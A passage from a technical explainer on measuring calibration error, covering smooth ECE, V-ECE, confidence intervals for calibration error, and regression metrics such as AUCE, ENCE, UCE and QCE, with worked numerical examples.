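where t runs from 0 to 1 and σ is the bandwidth. Residuals of opposite sign cancel if their predictions are close together compared with σ. The standard version sets σ equal to the resulting smECE, so the evaluator has nothing to tune. A caution about names comes from *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*: an older kernel measure is also called smooth ECE, is slower to compute and has a bias near 0 and 1.

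Some cancellation is desirable if the measure shouldn't jump when the model barely changes. Suppose a model gives every case a probability of 0.50 and the outcome occurs in half of them, so the model is calibrated. If the probability then rises to 0.51 for the cases in which the outcome will occur and falls to 0.49 for the others, the outcome always occurs at 0.51 and never at 0.49. The L1 calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.49, although each probability changed by only 0.01.

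The distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model calibrated. In the example it is at most 0.01, because moving every prediction back to 0.50 would calibrate the model. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses this distance as the standard for judging other measures. The smooth calibration error meets that standard. It is the largest possible average of w(f)(y − f) over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. Because of the slope limit, w must have similar values at 0.49 and 0.51, so the error in the example is only 0.005. The paper proves that the smooth calibration error matches, up to constant factors, a lower version of the distance that depends only on predictions and outcomes.

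Smooth ECE has a similar but looser link. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixes σ at 0.05 to make the results comparable with bins of that width, and gives the relation

d − σ ≤ smECE_σ ≤ (1 + 1/σ) d,

where d is the lower distance. A smooth ECE of 0.03 at this bandwidth means that d lies between 0.0014 and 0.08. Smooth ECE is therefore a stable measure, but it answers a different question from the L1 error, namely roughly how far the model is from a calibrated one.

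### Calibration error as avoidable loss

A third approach estimates the original calibration error by asking how much recalibration would help. The expected value of any proper score splits, as the Brier score does, into a calibration error and a remainder. The best possible recalibration removes the first part and leaves the second. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, write this as

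calibration error = Risk(f) − min_g Risk(g ∘ f),

where Risk is the expected loss, g is any function that turns the model's output into a new probability, and g ∘ f is the recalibrated model. Statisticians call the right-hand side an excess risk.

The classifier with 1,000 predictions from the previous section illustrates the identity. Its Brier score for whether the predicted class is right is 0.1673. Replacing the confidences 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 with the accuracies 0.86, 0.75 and 0.65 lowers the score to 0.1620. The difference of 0.0053 equals the squared calibration error found in that section.

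The identity turns estimation into an ordinary prediction problem of learning g from data and measuring the improvement. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) gives an early version that fits g by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The method determines its bins from the data and has no settings to tune. However, it evaluates g on the same cases used to fit it, so some of the measured improvement comes from fitting noise.

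The identity is also related to the smooth calibration error. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) shows that if g may change only gradually, the possible reduction in loss bounds this error from above and below.

A standard proper loss can't yield the L1 error in this way. Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.01 for a gap of 0.1 between stated probability and frequency, and 0.0001 for a gap of 0.01, whereas the L1 error requires penalties of 0.1 and 0.01. A loss can give the L1 penalties only if it has a sharp corner at the stated probability, and no single proper loss has one at every probability.

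### How V-ECE works

V-ECE, which Berta and colleagues published in 2026, solves this by using a different loss for each prediction. Every one of these losses is proper, so recalibration still can't do better than state the true frequency. For two classes and the L1 error, the algorithm is:

1. Divide the test set at random into five folds.
2. Train a recalibrator g on four of them, using the model's stated probabilities as inputs and the labels as targets.
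3. For each case in the fifth fold, compare the recalibrated probability g with the stated probability f. If g is higher, the case scores y − f, where y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not. If g is lower, the case scores f − y. If they are equal, it scores 0.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one, average the scores of all cases, and replace a negative result by zero.

The default recalibrator first applies temperature scaling and then adds up to 100 decision trees to correct the remaining miscalibration. The loss in step 3 is the score with its sign reversed, so the average score equals the loss that recalibration removes.

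Among all cases with the same stated probability f, let C be the frequency of the outcome. The average of y − f over these cases is C − f. The average score is therefore |C − f|, the quantity to measure, if g is on the same side of f as C, and −|C − f| if g is on the wrong side. A poor recalibrator can lower the expected estimate but never raise it above the true error, so V-ECE is a lower bound in expectation, apart from the final replacement of negative values, which can raise the average by at most about the size of the sampling noise.

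The L1 estimate depends on the recalibrator only through the sign of the gap it finds. Of the 500 predictions with confidence 0.95, 430 are right, so the correct confidence is 0.86. Suppose the recalibrator lowers the confidence to 0.80 instead. Each right prediction then scores 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 and each wrong one scores 0.95 − 0 = 0.95. The average is (430 × (−0.05) + 70 × 0.95)/500 = 0.09, which is the true gap. For the squared error, the estimate is the improvement in the Brier score, 0.0081 − 0.0036 = 0.0045, just over half of the true 0.0081. If the recalibrator had lowered the confidence to 0.70, the L1 estimate would still be 0.09, but the squared estimate would be negative.

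Choosing the side is hardest where C is close to f, but a mistake there has little effect. With more than two classes, the method makes the same comparison for each class and adds up the scores.

The held-out fold is essential. If g were each bin's accuracy on the same cases being scored, every chance deviation would automatically have the right sign, and the average score would equal the binned ECE, including its upward bias.

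No estimator of the L1 calibration error is unbiased for every model. Berta and colleagues prove this using a model that always predicts 0.5 when the true frequency is θ. The expected value of any estimate from n outcomes is a polynomial in θ, which is smooth, but the true error |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, so the two cannot match for every θ. An evaluator can only choose the kind of bias, and V-ECE underestimates the error on average.

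### Testing the estimators against a known error

Real datasets don't reveal the true frequencies, so Berta and colleagues built a partly artificial benchmark. They started with the predictions of eight kinds of model on 22 binary and 21 multiclass tabular datasets, which gave 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers. For each classifier, they trained TabICLv2, a neural network for tabular data, to predict the label from the classifier's output. They then drew new labels for the test cases from TabICLv2's probabilities, three times per classifier. These probabilities determine the true calibration error exactly. The median true L1 error was 0.012 for the binary classifiers and 0.057 for the multiclass ones.

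For the binary L1 error, most estimators fitted on the evaluation points overestimated the true error on 69 to 98% of the draws, while V-ECE with various recalibrators did so on 13 to 34%. The difference was larger in the multiclass case, where the kernel estimator overestimated the error on 99% of the draws and V-ECE on 5 to 10%. The next table gives the median ratio of the default V-ECE estimate to the true error.

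| Calibration error | Share of the true error recovered |
|---|---|
| Binary, L1 | 0.84 |
| Binary, squared | 0.37 |
| Multiclass, L1 | 0.72 |
| Multiclass, Euclidean distance | 0.71 |
| Multiclass, squared | 0.30 |

The pattern follows from the argument about signs. For squared errors, the recalibrator has to find the right frequency as well as the right side of the prediction. Because the squared V-ECE falls short of the true error by 60 to 70%, anyone who reads it as an estimate instead of a lower bound will think the model is much better calibrated than it is.

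V-ECE was the most accurate method for all three multiclass errors, but its advantage was smaller in the binary case. For the L1 error, the default version of V-ECE was statistically tied with an ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins, and V-ECE with a simpler three-parameter recalibrator was slightly ahead of both. For the squared error, V-ECE had a significant lead over the debiased estimator according to the paper's main text, but a table in the appendix shows no significant difference. For a two-class problem with several thousand test cases, knowing the likely direction of V-ECE's error is therefore more useful than its advantage in accuracy.

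The benchmark's "true" calibration errors are also imperfect, because TabICLv2 learned from at most 10,000 cases per classifier and its probabilities contain noise. This noise would give even a perfectly calibrated classifier a small positive "true" error. It may also make the artificial relation between output and frequency more irregular than the real one, and so harder to recover. All the classifiers worked on tabular data, and image or language models may be miscalibrated in other ways. Many of the binary classifiers were well calibrated, so the binary results mostly describe small errors, which every method estimates worst.

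### Confidence intervals

A single estimate of calibration error doesn't show how much it would change with another test set. A method for computing 90% confidence intervals produces intervals that contain the true value for 90% of test sets. Evaluators usually compute confidence intervals with the bootstrap. They draw many new test sets from the original one with replacement, recompute the estimate on each, and report the range that holds the central 90% or 95% of the results. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), for example, reports several binned and smooth estimates with bootstrap intervals.

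The bootstrap is unreliable when the calibration error is small. In each bin, the observed frequency in the original test set differs from the true frequency by chance, and the resampled sets vary around the observed frequency instead of the true one. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 test sets of 100 cases for each level of miscalibration. For nearly calibrated models, the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained the true error far less than 90% of the time.

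One method gives a confidence interval for the root-mean-square calibration error of the top predicted class, and it also extends to the few most likely classes. The method uses T, a debiased estimate of the squared error. For a miscalibrated model, the random variation of T shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test examples, and a standard interval of T plus or minus a multiple of its standard error is approximately right. For a calibrated model, T varies much less and follows a different distribution. The method therefore adjusts the lower end of the interval when T is close to zero, and includes zero if T is below a threshold that a calibrated model would exceed only 10% of the time. Taking square roots of the endpoints gives an interval for the calibration error. In simulations, the intervals had about the intended coverage and were shorter than those of two other valid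 methods.

Standard formulas fail for the L1 error where the calibration gap is zero, because the absolute value has a corner there. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) gives confidence intervals for the L1 error that become valid as the test set grows.

The choice of confidence interval can change whether a model appears miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues examined a model that distinguishes patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people and estimated its calibration error at 4.52%. The bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggested that the model was miscalibrated. Their own interval ran from 0 to 8.27%, so the data are compatible with perfect calibration and also with an error of 8%.

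Small test sets are common for language models. Sun and colleagues asked four models 100 multiple-choice questions on business ethics and had them state their confidence. The ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B. Only the first was significantly miscalibrated. A calibrated model can easily get values like the other three by chance. If it is right on 70% of 100 questions and its answers are spread evenly over four of the bins, the formula gives an expected ECE of 7%. The other three models may still be miscalibrated, because 100 questions are too few to detect a moderate error.

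All these methods assume that the model has never seen the test cases. When Sun and colleagues replaced part of the test set with images from the network's training data, the estimated calibration error fell. With training images alone, it was close to zero, because the network had learned to give those images the right label with near certainty.

### When two models differ by less than the noise

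Sun and colleagues also compared networks trained and recalibrated in different ways. Some of their results for the top class are below. Focal loss is a training loss that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

| Dataset and network | Method | Estimated error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | Temperature scaling | 5.20% | 4.26–5.99% |
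| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | Focal loss | 7.66% | 6.80–8.43% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | Temperature scaling | 5.84% | 4.92–6.64% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | Focal loss | 6.18% | 5.27–6.97% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | Temperature scaling | 1.05% | 0–2.34% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | Focal loss | 1.19% | 0–2.15% |

For DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100 the intervals don't overlap, so temperature scaling gave the better-calibrated network. For ResNet-110 they overlap almost entirely, so a reader can't tell which method was better. On CIFAR-10 neither network can be distinguished from a calibrated one, and ranking them by 1.05% against 1.19% would be meaningless.

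When two models are tested on the same cases, a confidence interval for the difference between their calibration errors is a better comparison than a separate interval for each model, because it accounts for the fact that an unusually hard test set may raise both errors together. This interval can exclude zero even when the separate intervals overlap, so overlap doesn't prove that the models are equally well calibrated. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the data don't settle which model is better calibrated, but the ends of the interval still show how large the difference could plausibly be.

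When a paper reports only a binned ECE, readers can roughly estimate how much it would vary by chance. The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy a varies between test sets of n cases with a standard deviation of about 0.6 × √(a(1 − a)/n). With an accuracy of 0.9, this is 0.006 for 1,000 cases and 0.002 for 10,000, so the ECEs of two calibrated models tested on separate sets of 1,000 cases will often differ by 0.01. Using more bins raises the average ECE but hardly changes this variation.

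The upward bias can also make one model look worse calibrated than another when their true calibration errors are equal. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, one with an accuracy of 0.95 and the other with 0.75. With 1,000 cases and 15 equal-mass bins, their expected ECEs are 0.021 and 0.042, so the less accurate model looks twice as badly calibrated. It would also look worse on most other test samples of the same size. A debiased estimate or a larger test set reduces the problem.

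A bias that is similar for all the models does little harm to their ranking. In the benchmark of Berta and colleagues, smooth ECE and the ECE with isotonic bins overestimated the binary L1 error but ordered the eight models of each dataset better than V-ECE did. Their rank correlations with the true order were 0.7 to 0.8, against 0.6 to 0.7 for V-ECE. For the multiclass errors, V-ECE gave the best order. The difference between two V-ECE values isn't a lower bound on the difference between the true errors, because each value may fall short of its true error by a different amount.

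## How is calibration error defined for a regression model?

The calibration error of a classifier compares confidence with accuracy, and neither has a direct counterpart when the target is a number. A model that estimates the distance to a parked car as 20 metres is almost never exactly right, because the true distance might be 19.6 or 20.3 metres, so its accuracy is always close to zero. The standard deviation σ that it predicts with the estimate is a length in metres, not a probability. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022), in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*, found broad agreement on how to define and measure calibration for classifiers, but competing definitions and metrics for regression.

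Most proposals follow one of two approaches. Some measure how often the true value lies inside a stated interval, so coverage replaces accuracy and the nominal level replaces confidence. Others group cases with similar σ and check whether the errors are as large as σ implies. *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* (Scalia, Grambow and colleagues, 2019) calls these confidence-based and error-based calibration. A coverage measure is statistically stable because it uses every test case at every level, whereas an error-based measure uses only one group's cases for each comparison. But the error-based measure directly shows how far off a prediction with a given σ is likely to be.

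### An example with a constant mistake in σ

One example can illustrate all the measures. Suppose the distance model has no bias and its errors follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation differs between photographs. The true variance averages 4 square metres. For every photograph, the model predicts a standard deviation that is s times the true one.

With s = 1 the model is calibrated. With s = 0.5 it is overconfident, because it predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre where the errors have a standard deviation of 2 metres. With s = 2 it is underconfident, because it predicts 4 metres for the same errors.

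### Coverage at a single level

The simplest measure is the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP), which is the coverage at one nominal level:

PICP = (1/n) Σ 1{l_i ≤ y_i ≤ u_i},

where l_i and u_i are the ends of the interval for case i, y_i is the true value, and 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, advise aiming for a value very close to the nominal level or marginally above it. To get an error that is zero for a calibrated model, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) takes the absolute difference between coverage and nominal level.

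For a model that states a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and for normal errors, the central interval of level p, which leaves equal probability on both sides, is

μ ± Φ⁻¹((p+1)/2) σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.9 the multiplier is 1.64. In the example, the interval of the overconfident model reaches only 0.82 true standard deviations to each side, so it covers 59% of the outcomes. The interval of the underconfident model reaches 3.29 and covers 99.9%.

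Errors as large as the one at s = 0.5 occur in practice. In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate a young person's age from a scan of the hand, and its 90% intervals contained only about 50% of the true ages. To correct this, they had to multiply every σ by 2.54, which corresponds to s = 0.39 in the example. With normal errors, that s would give 48% coverage.

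Which of two models looks worse can depend on the level at which coverage is measured. At 90%, the overconfident model misses its target by 31 percentage points and the underconfident one by only 10, because coverage can't exceed 100%. At 50%, the overconfident model covers 26% of outcomes, a miss of 24 points, and the underconfident one covers 82%, a miss of 32 points.

### The quantile score of Kuleshov and colleagues

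Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, check calibration at many levels, using one-sided quantiles instead of intervals. For a calibrated model, 30% of true values lie at or below the predicted 30% quantile, and likewise for every other level.

Let F_i(y) be the probability that the model gives to an outcome of at most y in case i. For each chosen level p_j, the evaluator computes p̂_j, the share of test cases with F_i(y_i) ≤ p_j. The score is

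Σ_j w_j (p_j − p̂_j)².

Kuleshov and colleagues set all the weights w_j to 1. As an alternative they mention weights proportional to the number of true values below each quantile, so that levels with little data count for less.

At s = 0.5, 26% of the true distances lie below the stated 10% quantile. Adding up the squared gaps at the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 gives a score of 0.113. Because the score is a sum, it grows with the number of levels, and the same model scores about 1.3 with 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99. Wibbeke and colleagues describe a variant that takes the square root of the average squared gap, which is 0.11 in both cases. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) reports a mean absolute calibration error over quantile levels, which doesn't grow with the number of levels either.

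### AUCE

The area under the calibration error curve (AUCE) combines central intervals with the idea of checking all levels. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, introduced it to accompany a ranking metric in a comparison of uncertainty methods, and regard it as a natural generalisation of the expected calibration error to regression. To compute it:

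1. Choose 100 levels p between 0 and 1.
2. For each level, form the interval μ ± Φ⁻¹((p+1)/2)σ around every prediction.
3. Count the share p̂ of true values that fall inside their intervals.
4. Plot the absolute difference |p − p̂| against p, and take the area under this curve.

For the example, the area has a closed form. Write z_p for the multiplier Φ⁻¹((p+1)/2), and let Z be a standard normal variable. The coverage at level p is then the probability that |Z| ≤ s z_p. If we pick p at random, evenly between 0 and 1, z_p has the same distribution as the absolute value of a second standard normal variable Z′, because |Z′| is at most z_p with probability p. The coverage averaged over all levels is therefore

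P(|Z| ≤ s|Z′|) = P(|Z/Z′| ≤ s) = (2/π) arctan s.

The last step holds because the ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The nominal level averages 1/2. For s below 1 the coverage is too low at every level, and for s above 1 it is too high at every level, so the area equals the difference between the two averages:

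AUCE = |1/2 − (2/π) arctan s|.

This gives an AUCE of 0.205 for both s = 0.5 and s = 2, and 0.033 for s = 0.9. The coverage curves for s = 0.5 and s = 2 are mirror images across the diagonal of the coverage plot, so the area between each curve and the diagonal is the same. An AUCE of 0.205 means coverage differs from the nominal level by 20.5 percentage points on average.

The AUCE can't exceed 0.5. A model reaches that value if its intervals are so narrow that they contain no outcomes, or so wide that even the 1% interval contains every outcome.

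Other works report the same kind of average under different names. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) calls the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal the miscalibration area. Wibbeke and colleagues list an average over any chosen set of levels as the expectation of coverage probability error. The result depends on the levels chosen. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023) averages over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, which in the example would give 0.215 for s = 0.5 and 0.226 for s = 2.

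Using one-sided quantiles instead of central intervals changes the AUCE much more. For a model without bias, such as the one in the example, it halves the area exactly, from 0.205 to 0.102. Readers comparing AUCE values from two papers should first check which kind of level each paper used.

### Central intervals and quantiles when the mean is biased

A model whose quantiles are calibrated at every level also has calibrated central intervals. If 5% of the outcomes lie below the 5% quantile and 95% below the 95% quantile, 90% must lie in between. The reverse doesn't hold, because a central 90% interval can contain 90% of the outcomes while 2% lie below it and 8% above.

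Suppose the model predicts the correct σ of 2 metres, but its predicted mean distance is 1 metre too high for every car. The true distance then falls below the predicted median 69% of the time instead of 50%, and the area between the quantile curve and the diagonal is 0.138. The 90% central interval still contains 86% of the true distances, so the AUCE is only 0.038.

A larger σ can hide the bias almost completely. If the model puts every car 2 metres too far away and states a σ of 2.83 metres, its 50%, 90% and 95% central intervals cover 46%, 91% and 96% of the outcomes. A coverage plot would look nearly perfect, although 84% of the true distances are shorter than the stated median.

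One-sided quantiles are therefore the better check when only one direction of error is dangerous. Conformal prediction methods use held-out data to build intervals with a chosen coverage. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* points out that evaluations of these methods usually report coverage and interval length, neither of which measures quantile calibration directly.

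Central intervals also need to be checked separately, because recalibration can improve other scores without improving the intervals. In *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020), recalibration increased the calibration error of central intervals on six of eight benchmark datasets, though only one increase was large, from 0.043 to 0.105.

### ENCE

The coverage measures above pool all the test cases, so opposite errors can cancel. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed a condition closer to the one for classifiers. Among all cases with the same stated σ, the average squared error should equal σ²:

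E[(μ(X) − Y)² | σ(X)² = σ²] = σ² for every σ.

Küppers and colleagues call this "variance calibration". *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) uses the term "consistency" and reserves "adaptivity" for calibration among cases with similar input features.

Hardly any two cases share exactly the same σ, so Levi and colleagues group them. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) follows from these steps:

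1. Sort the test cases by σ and divide them into M bins with the same number of cases.
2. In each bin j, compute the root of the mean predicted variance, RMV(j).
3. Compute the root of the mean squared error in the same bin, RMSE(j).
4. Divide the absolute difference between the two by RMV(j), and average the results:

ENCE = (1/M) Σ_j |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

Step 4 divides by the predicted error because larger predicted uncertainties naturally come with larger errors. The division also removes the unit, so an ENCE of 0.2 means that the actual error differs from the predicted error by 20% of the predicted error, on average over the bins. Papers often report ENCE as a percentage.

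In the example, RMV is s times RMSE in every bin, so

ENCE = |1 − 1/s|.

The overconfident model with s = 0.5 has an ENCE of 1, and the underconfident model with s = 2 has an ENCE of 0.5. Because the predicted error is in the denominator, overconfidence can raise the ENCE without limit, whereas the ENCE of a model that is underconfident in every bin stays below 1. A model that predicts a quarter of the true standard deviation has an ENCE of 3, and one that predicts four times the true value has an ENCE of 0.75.

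Doubling all of a model's errors and all of its σ values leaves the ENCE unchanged, so a low ENCE doesn't mean that the predictions are accurate. Wibbeke and colleagues count the ENCE among the measures that also reflect accuracy because it contains the RMSE, but its formula doesn't support this.

The cases have to be sorted by σ. The procedure printed in Yang and Yee sorts them by the target value y, but evaluators may group cases only by information available before the outcome. Even a calibrated model tends to predict too low for the cases with the highest true values, so it would fail a check that sorts by y.

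The ENCE is noisier than the AUCE because each bin contains only a fraction of the test cases. For a perfectly calibrated model with normal errors, the expected ENCE on n cases is about √(M/(πn)). With 1,000 cases and 20 bins this is 0.08, which is close to the true value of 0.11 for a model with s = 0.9. On the same cases, the AUCE of the calibrated model would be about 0.01, compared with 0.033 for s = 0.9.

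*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses the ENCE to measure how calibration varies across the test cases, but describes it as sensitive to outliers. Suppose the model is calibrated and each of the 20 bins holds 50 cases. If one error in a bin with σ = 2 metres is 40 metres, the RMSE of that bin triples to 6 metres and the ENCE rises by 0.10, while the coverage at any level changes by at most 0.001.

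### UCE

The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) of Laves and colleagues also compares predicted with actual error size, but with variances instead of standard deviations and without the normalisation:

UCE = Σ_j (|B_j|/n) · |MSE(j) − MV(j)|,

where MSE(j) is the mean squared error in bin B_j and MV(j) is the mean predicted variance. The bins have equal width on the variance scale, so they can contain very different numbers of cases, and the weights |B_j|/n account for this.

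The UCE is in squared units of the target. In the example, it is |1 − s²| times the average true variance, which gives 3 square metres for s = 0.5 and 12 for s = 2. If the evaluator measured distances in centimetres, the same models would have UCEs of 30,000 and 120,000 square centimetres.

Laves and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling all targets to the range from 0 to 1 and reporting the UCE in percent, but the UCE is still hard to interpret without the mean squared error. Before recalibration, their network for estimating age had a UCE of 0.31% and a mean squared error of 0.35% on the same scale, so the stated variances can have accounted for only a small part of the squared error.

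Results on object detectors, which are networks that draw boxes around the objects in a photograph, show how strongly scale affects the UCE. Küppers and colleagues tested the RetinaNet detector on two datasets. Its ENCE was 0.491 on photographs of road traffic and 0.530 on photographs of everyday scenes, so its relative errors in σ were similar. Its UCE was 40 on the traffic photographs and 553 on the everyday scenes. The UCE is therefore suitable for comparing models on one dataset with fixed units, but not for comparing datasets.

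### QCE

Küppers and colleagues combined both approaches in the quantile calibration error (QCE), which checks coverage separately within groups of similar σ. For each case, they compute the squared error divided by the predicted variance,

ε_i = (y_i − μ_i)² / σ_i².

If the model is calibrated and its errors are normal, ε follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. For a level τ, the evaluator looks up the value a_τ that such a variable stays below with probability τ. The condition ε_i ≤ a_τ is equivalent to y_i lying inside the central interval of level τ. The evaluator then sorts the cases into bins by σ, computes the share freq(j) that meets the condition in each bin, and averages the gaps:

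QCE(τ) = Σ_j (|B_j|/n) · |freq(j) − τ|.

If the 90% intervals cover 80% of the outcomes in the half of the cases with small σ and 100% in the other half, the PICP is exactly 0.90, but the QCE is 0.10. Küppers and colleagues also average the QCE over 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95. This mean QCE is never lower than the average gap between pooled coverage and the nominal level, taken over the same levels. The two are equal in the example with the constant factor s because every bin has the same coverage, so the mean QCE over all levels is 0.205 for both s = 0.5 and s = 2.

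The QCE also applies to several quantities at once, such as the horizontal and vertical position of an object. The interval then becomes an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, whose shape depends on the predicted variances and correlations. A model can look better calibrated when each quantity is checked alone. For example, if the two position errors are independent and the model predicts half the true standard deviation for both, each 90% interval covers 59% of the true values, but the 90% ellipse covers only 44% of the true positions.

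### Outputs, units and the normal assumption

The next table lists what a model must provide for each measure, and how to read the result.

| Measure | Required output | Unit | Range | Relies on a normal distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICP | Interval at one level | Share of cases | 0 to 1; ideal value is the nominal level | Only if σ determines the interval |
| Kuleshov score | Distribution, or quantiles at several levels | None | 0 up to at most the number of levels | Only if σ determines the quantiles |
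| AUCE | Mean and σ, or central intervals at many levels | Share of cases | 0 to 0.5 | Yes, in the original version |
| ENCE | Mean and σ | None (relative error) | 0 to infinity | No, but the variance must be finite |
| UCE | Mean and variance | Target unit squared | 0 to infinity | No, but the variance must be finite |
| QCE | Mean and σ, or intervals and a measure of spread | Share of cases | 0 to 1 | Yes with several targets; not necessarily with one |

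The formulas for the UCE and the ENCE use only the mean and the variance, although Küppers and colleagues write that both measures presuppose normal distributions. Neither measure can therefore show whether the errors are normal. Suppose the model states the correct σ for every case, but the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal one. The true ENCE and UCE are zero, but the AUCE is 0.07. Intervals that assume normal errors cover 61% of the outcomes at the 50% level, 90% at the 90% level and 97% at the 99% level, so a check at the 90% level alone would miss the problem.

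Heavy-tailed errors are common enough to affect which metrics can be reported. Küppers and colleagues examined another object detector, Faster R-CNN, and found that its errors resembled a Cauchy distribution more than a normal one. The Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, so they couldn't report the UCE or the ENCE for the version that predicted Cauchy distributions.

According to Küppers and colleagues, correct error sizes guarantee correct quantiles if the model is unbiased and the true values are normally distributed around its predictions. The Laplace example fails the normality condition. The model that puts every car 2 metres too far away is biased, so its quantiles are wrong even though its ENCE is zero, because its predicted σ of 2.83 metres equals its root-mean-square error.

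Distribution calibration is a stricter condition that covers both cases. It requires that, among all inputs that receive the same predicted distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. It is the counterpart of full-vector calibration for classifiers, and it implies calibrated quantiles and, when the variance is finite, variance calibration. The biased model shows that variance calibration does not imply distribution calibration, although Küppers and colleagues describe variance calibration as the most restrictive definition.

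### Why the direction has to accompany the number

Here are the results for the constant factor s side by side, with the Kuleshov score at nine levels.

| Measure | s = 0.5 (overconfident) | s = 0.9 (slightly overconfident) | s = 2 (underconfident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.999 |
| Kuleshov score | 0.113 | 0.003 | 0.130 |
| AUCE and mean QCE | 0.205 | 0.033 | 0.205 |
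| ENCE | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| UCE | 3 m² | 0.76 m² | 12 m² |

Only the coverage shows the direction of the error. The AUCE is the same for the overconfident model (s = 0.5) and the underconfident one (s = 2), the ENCE is twice as high for the overconfident model, and the UCE is four times as high for the underconfident one. The two models need opposite corrections, and their errors have different consequences. If a car kept clear of each 90% interval for an obstacle's position, the obstacle would be outside the interval 41% of the time with the overconfident model. With the underconfident model, this would happen only once in a thousand cases, but the car would brake too early and too often.

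You also can't guess from the type of model whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. The medical networks of Laves and colleagues were mostly overconfident. Yang and Yee predicted the aerodynamic forces on a missile with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. They found that the predictions became increasingly underconfident as the ensemble grew from 2 to 16 networks.

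An evaluator can split the AUCE into the areas above and below the diagonal and report them separately, as Berta and colleagues do for the overconfident and underconfident parts of a classifier's error. In the example, the AUCE is 0.205 for both values of s, but the area lies entirely below the diagonal for s = 0.5 and entirely above it for s = 2.

For error size, a convenient companion is the factor that Laves and colleagues use for recalibration,

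√((1/n) Σ (y_i − μ_i)² / σ_i²),

the root mean square of the errors measured in units of the stated σ. It is 2 for s = 0.5 and 0.5 for s = 2. A value above 1 means that the stated uncertainties are too small overall, and multiplying every σ by it corrects a constant mistake. It is an average over all cases, however, so it can equal 1 for a model that is overconfident at small σ and underconfident at large σ. The plot of RMSE against RMV for each bin, which Levi and colleagues recommend, shows where each kind of error occurs.

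## Do the regression measures agree with one another?

The parked cars example showed that the choice of measure can decide which of two models looks worse, even when their only error is a constant factor in σ. Real models have several errors at once, and Wibbeke and colleagues tested how often the measures disagree in that case.

### Thirteen metrics on 26 datasets

They used 16 public datasets with 164 to 34,941 cases, and ten synthetic datasets of 1,000 cases computed from known functions without noise. On each dataset they trained a deep ensemble of five small networks. Each network learned from its own resample of the training data and predicted a mean and a variance. They tested the ensemble on the remaining 30% of the cases.

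Six of the 13 metrics come from the previous section: the PICP at the 95% level, the Kuleshov score, the average coverage error over several levels, the ENCE, the UCE and the QCE. The coverage width-based criterion, defined below, is another. Wibbeke and colleagues added the root-mean-square error (RMSE), sharpness and four proper scores:

- The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true value. For a normal distribution it is ½[(y − μ)²/σ² + ln(2πσ²)].
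- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the true value, integrated over all values. For a single number without any uncertainty, it equals the absolute error.
- The interval score is the width of an interval of level 1 − α, plus 2/α times the distance by which the true value lies outside it.
- The pinball loss charges a predicted quantile for its distance from the true value, at a higher rate on the side where the true value should rarely fall.

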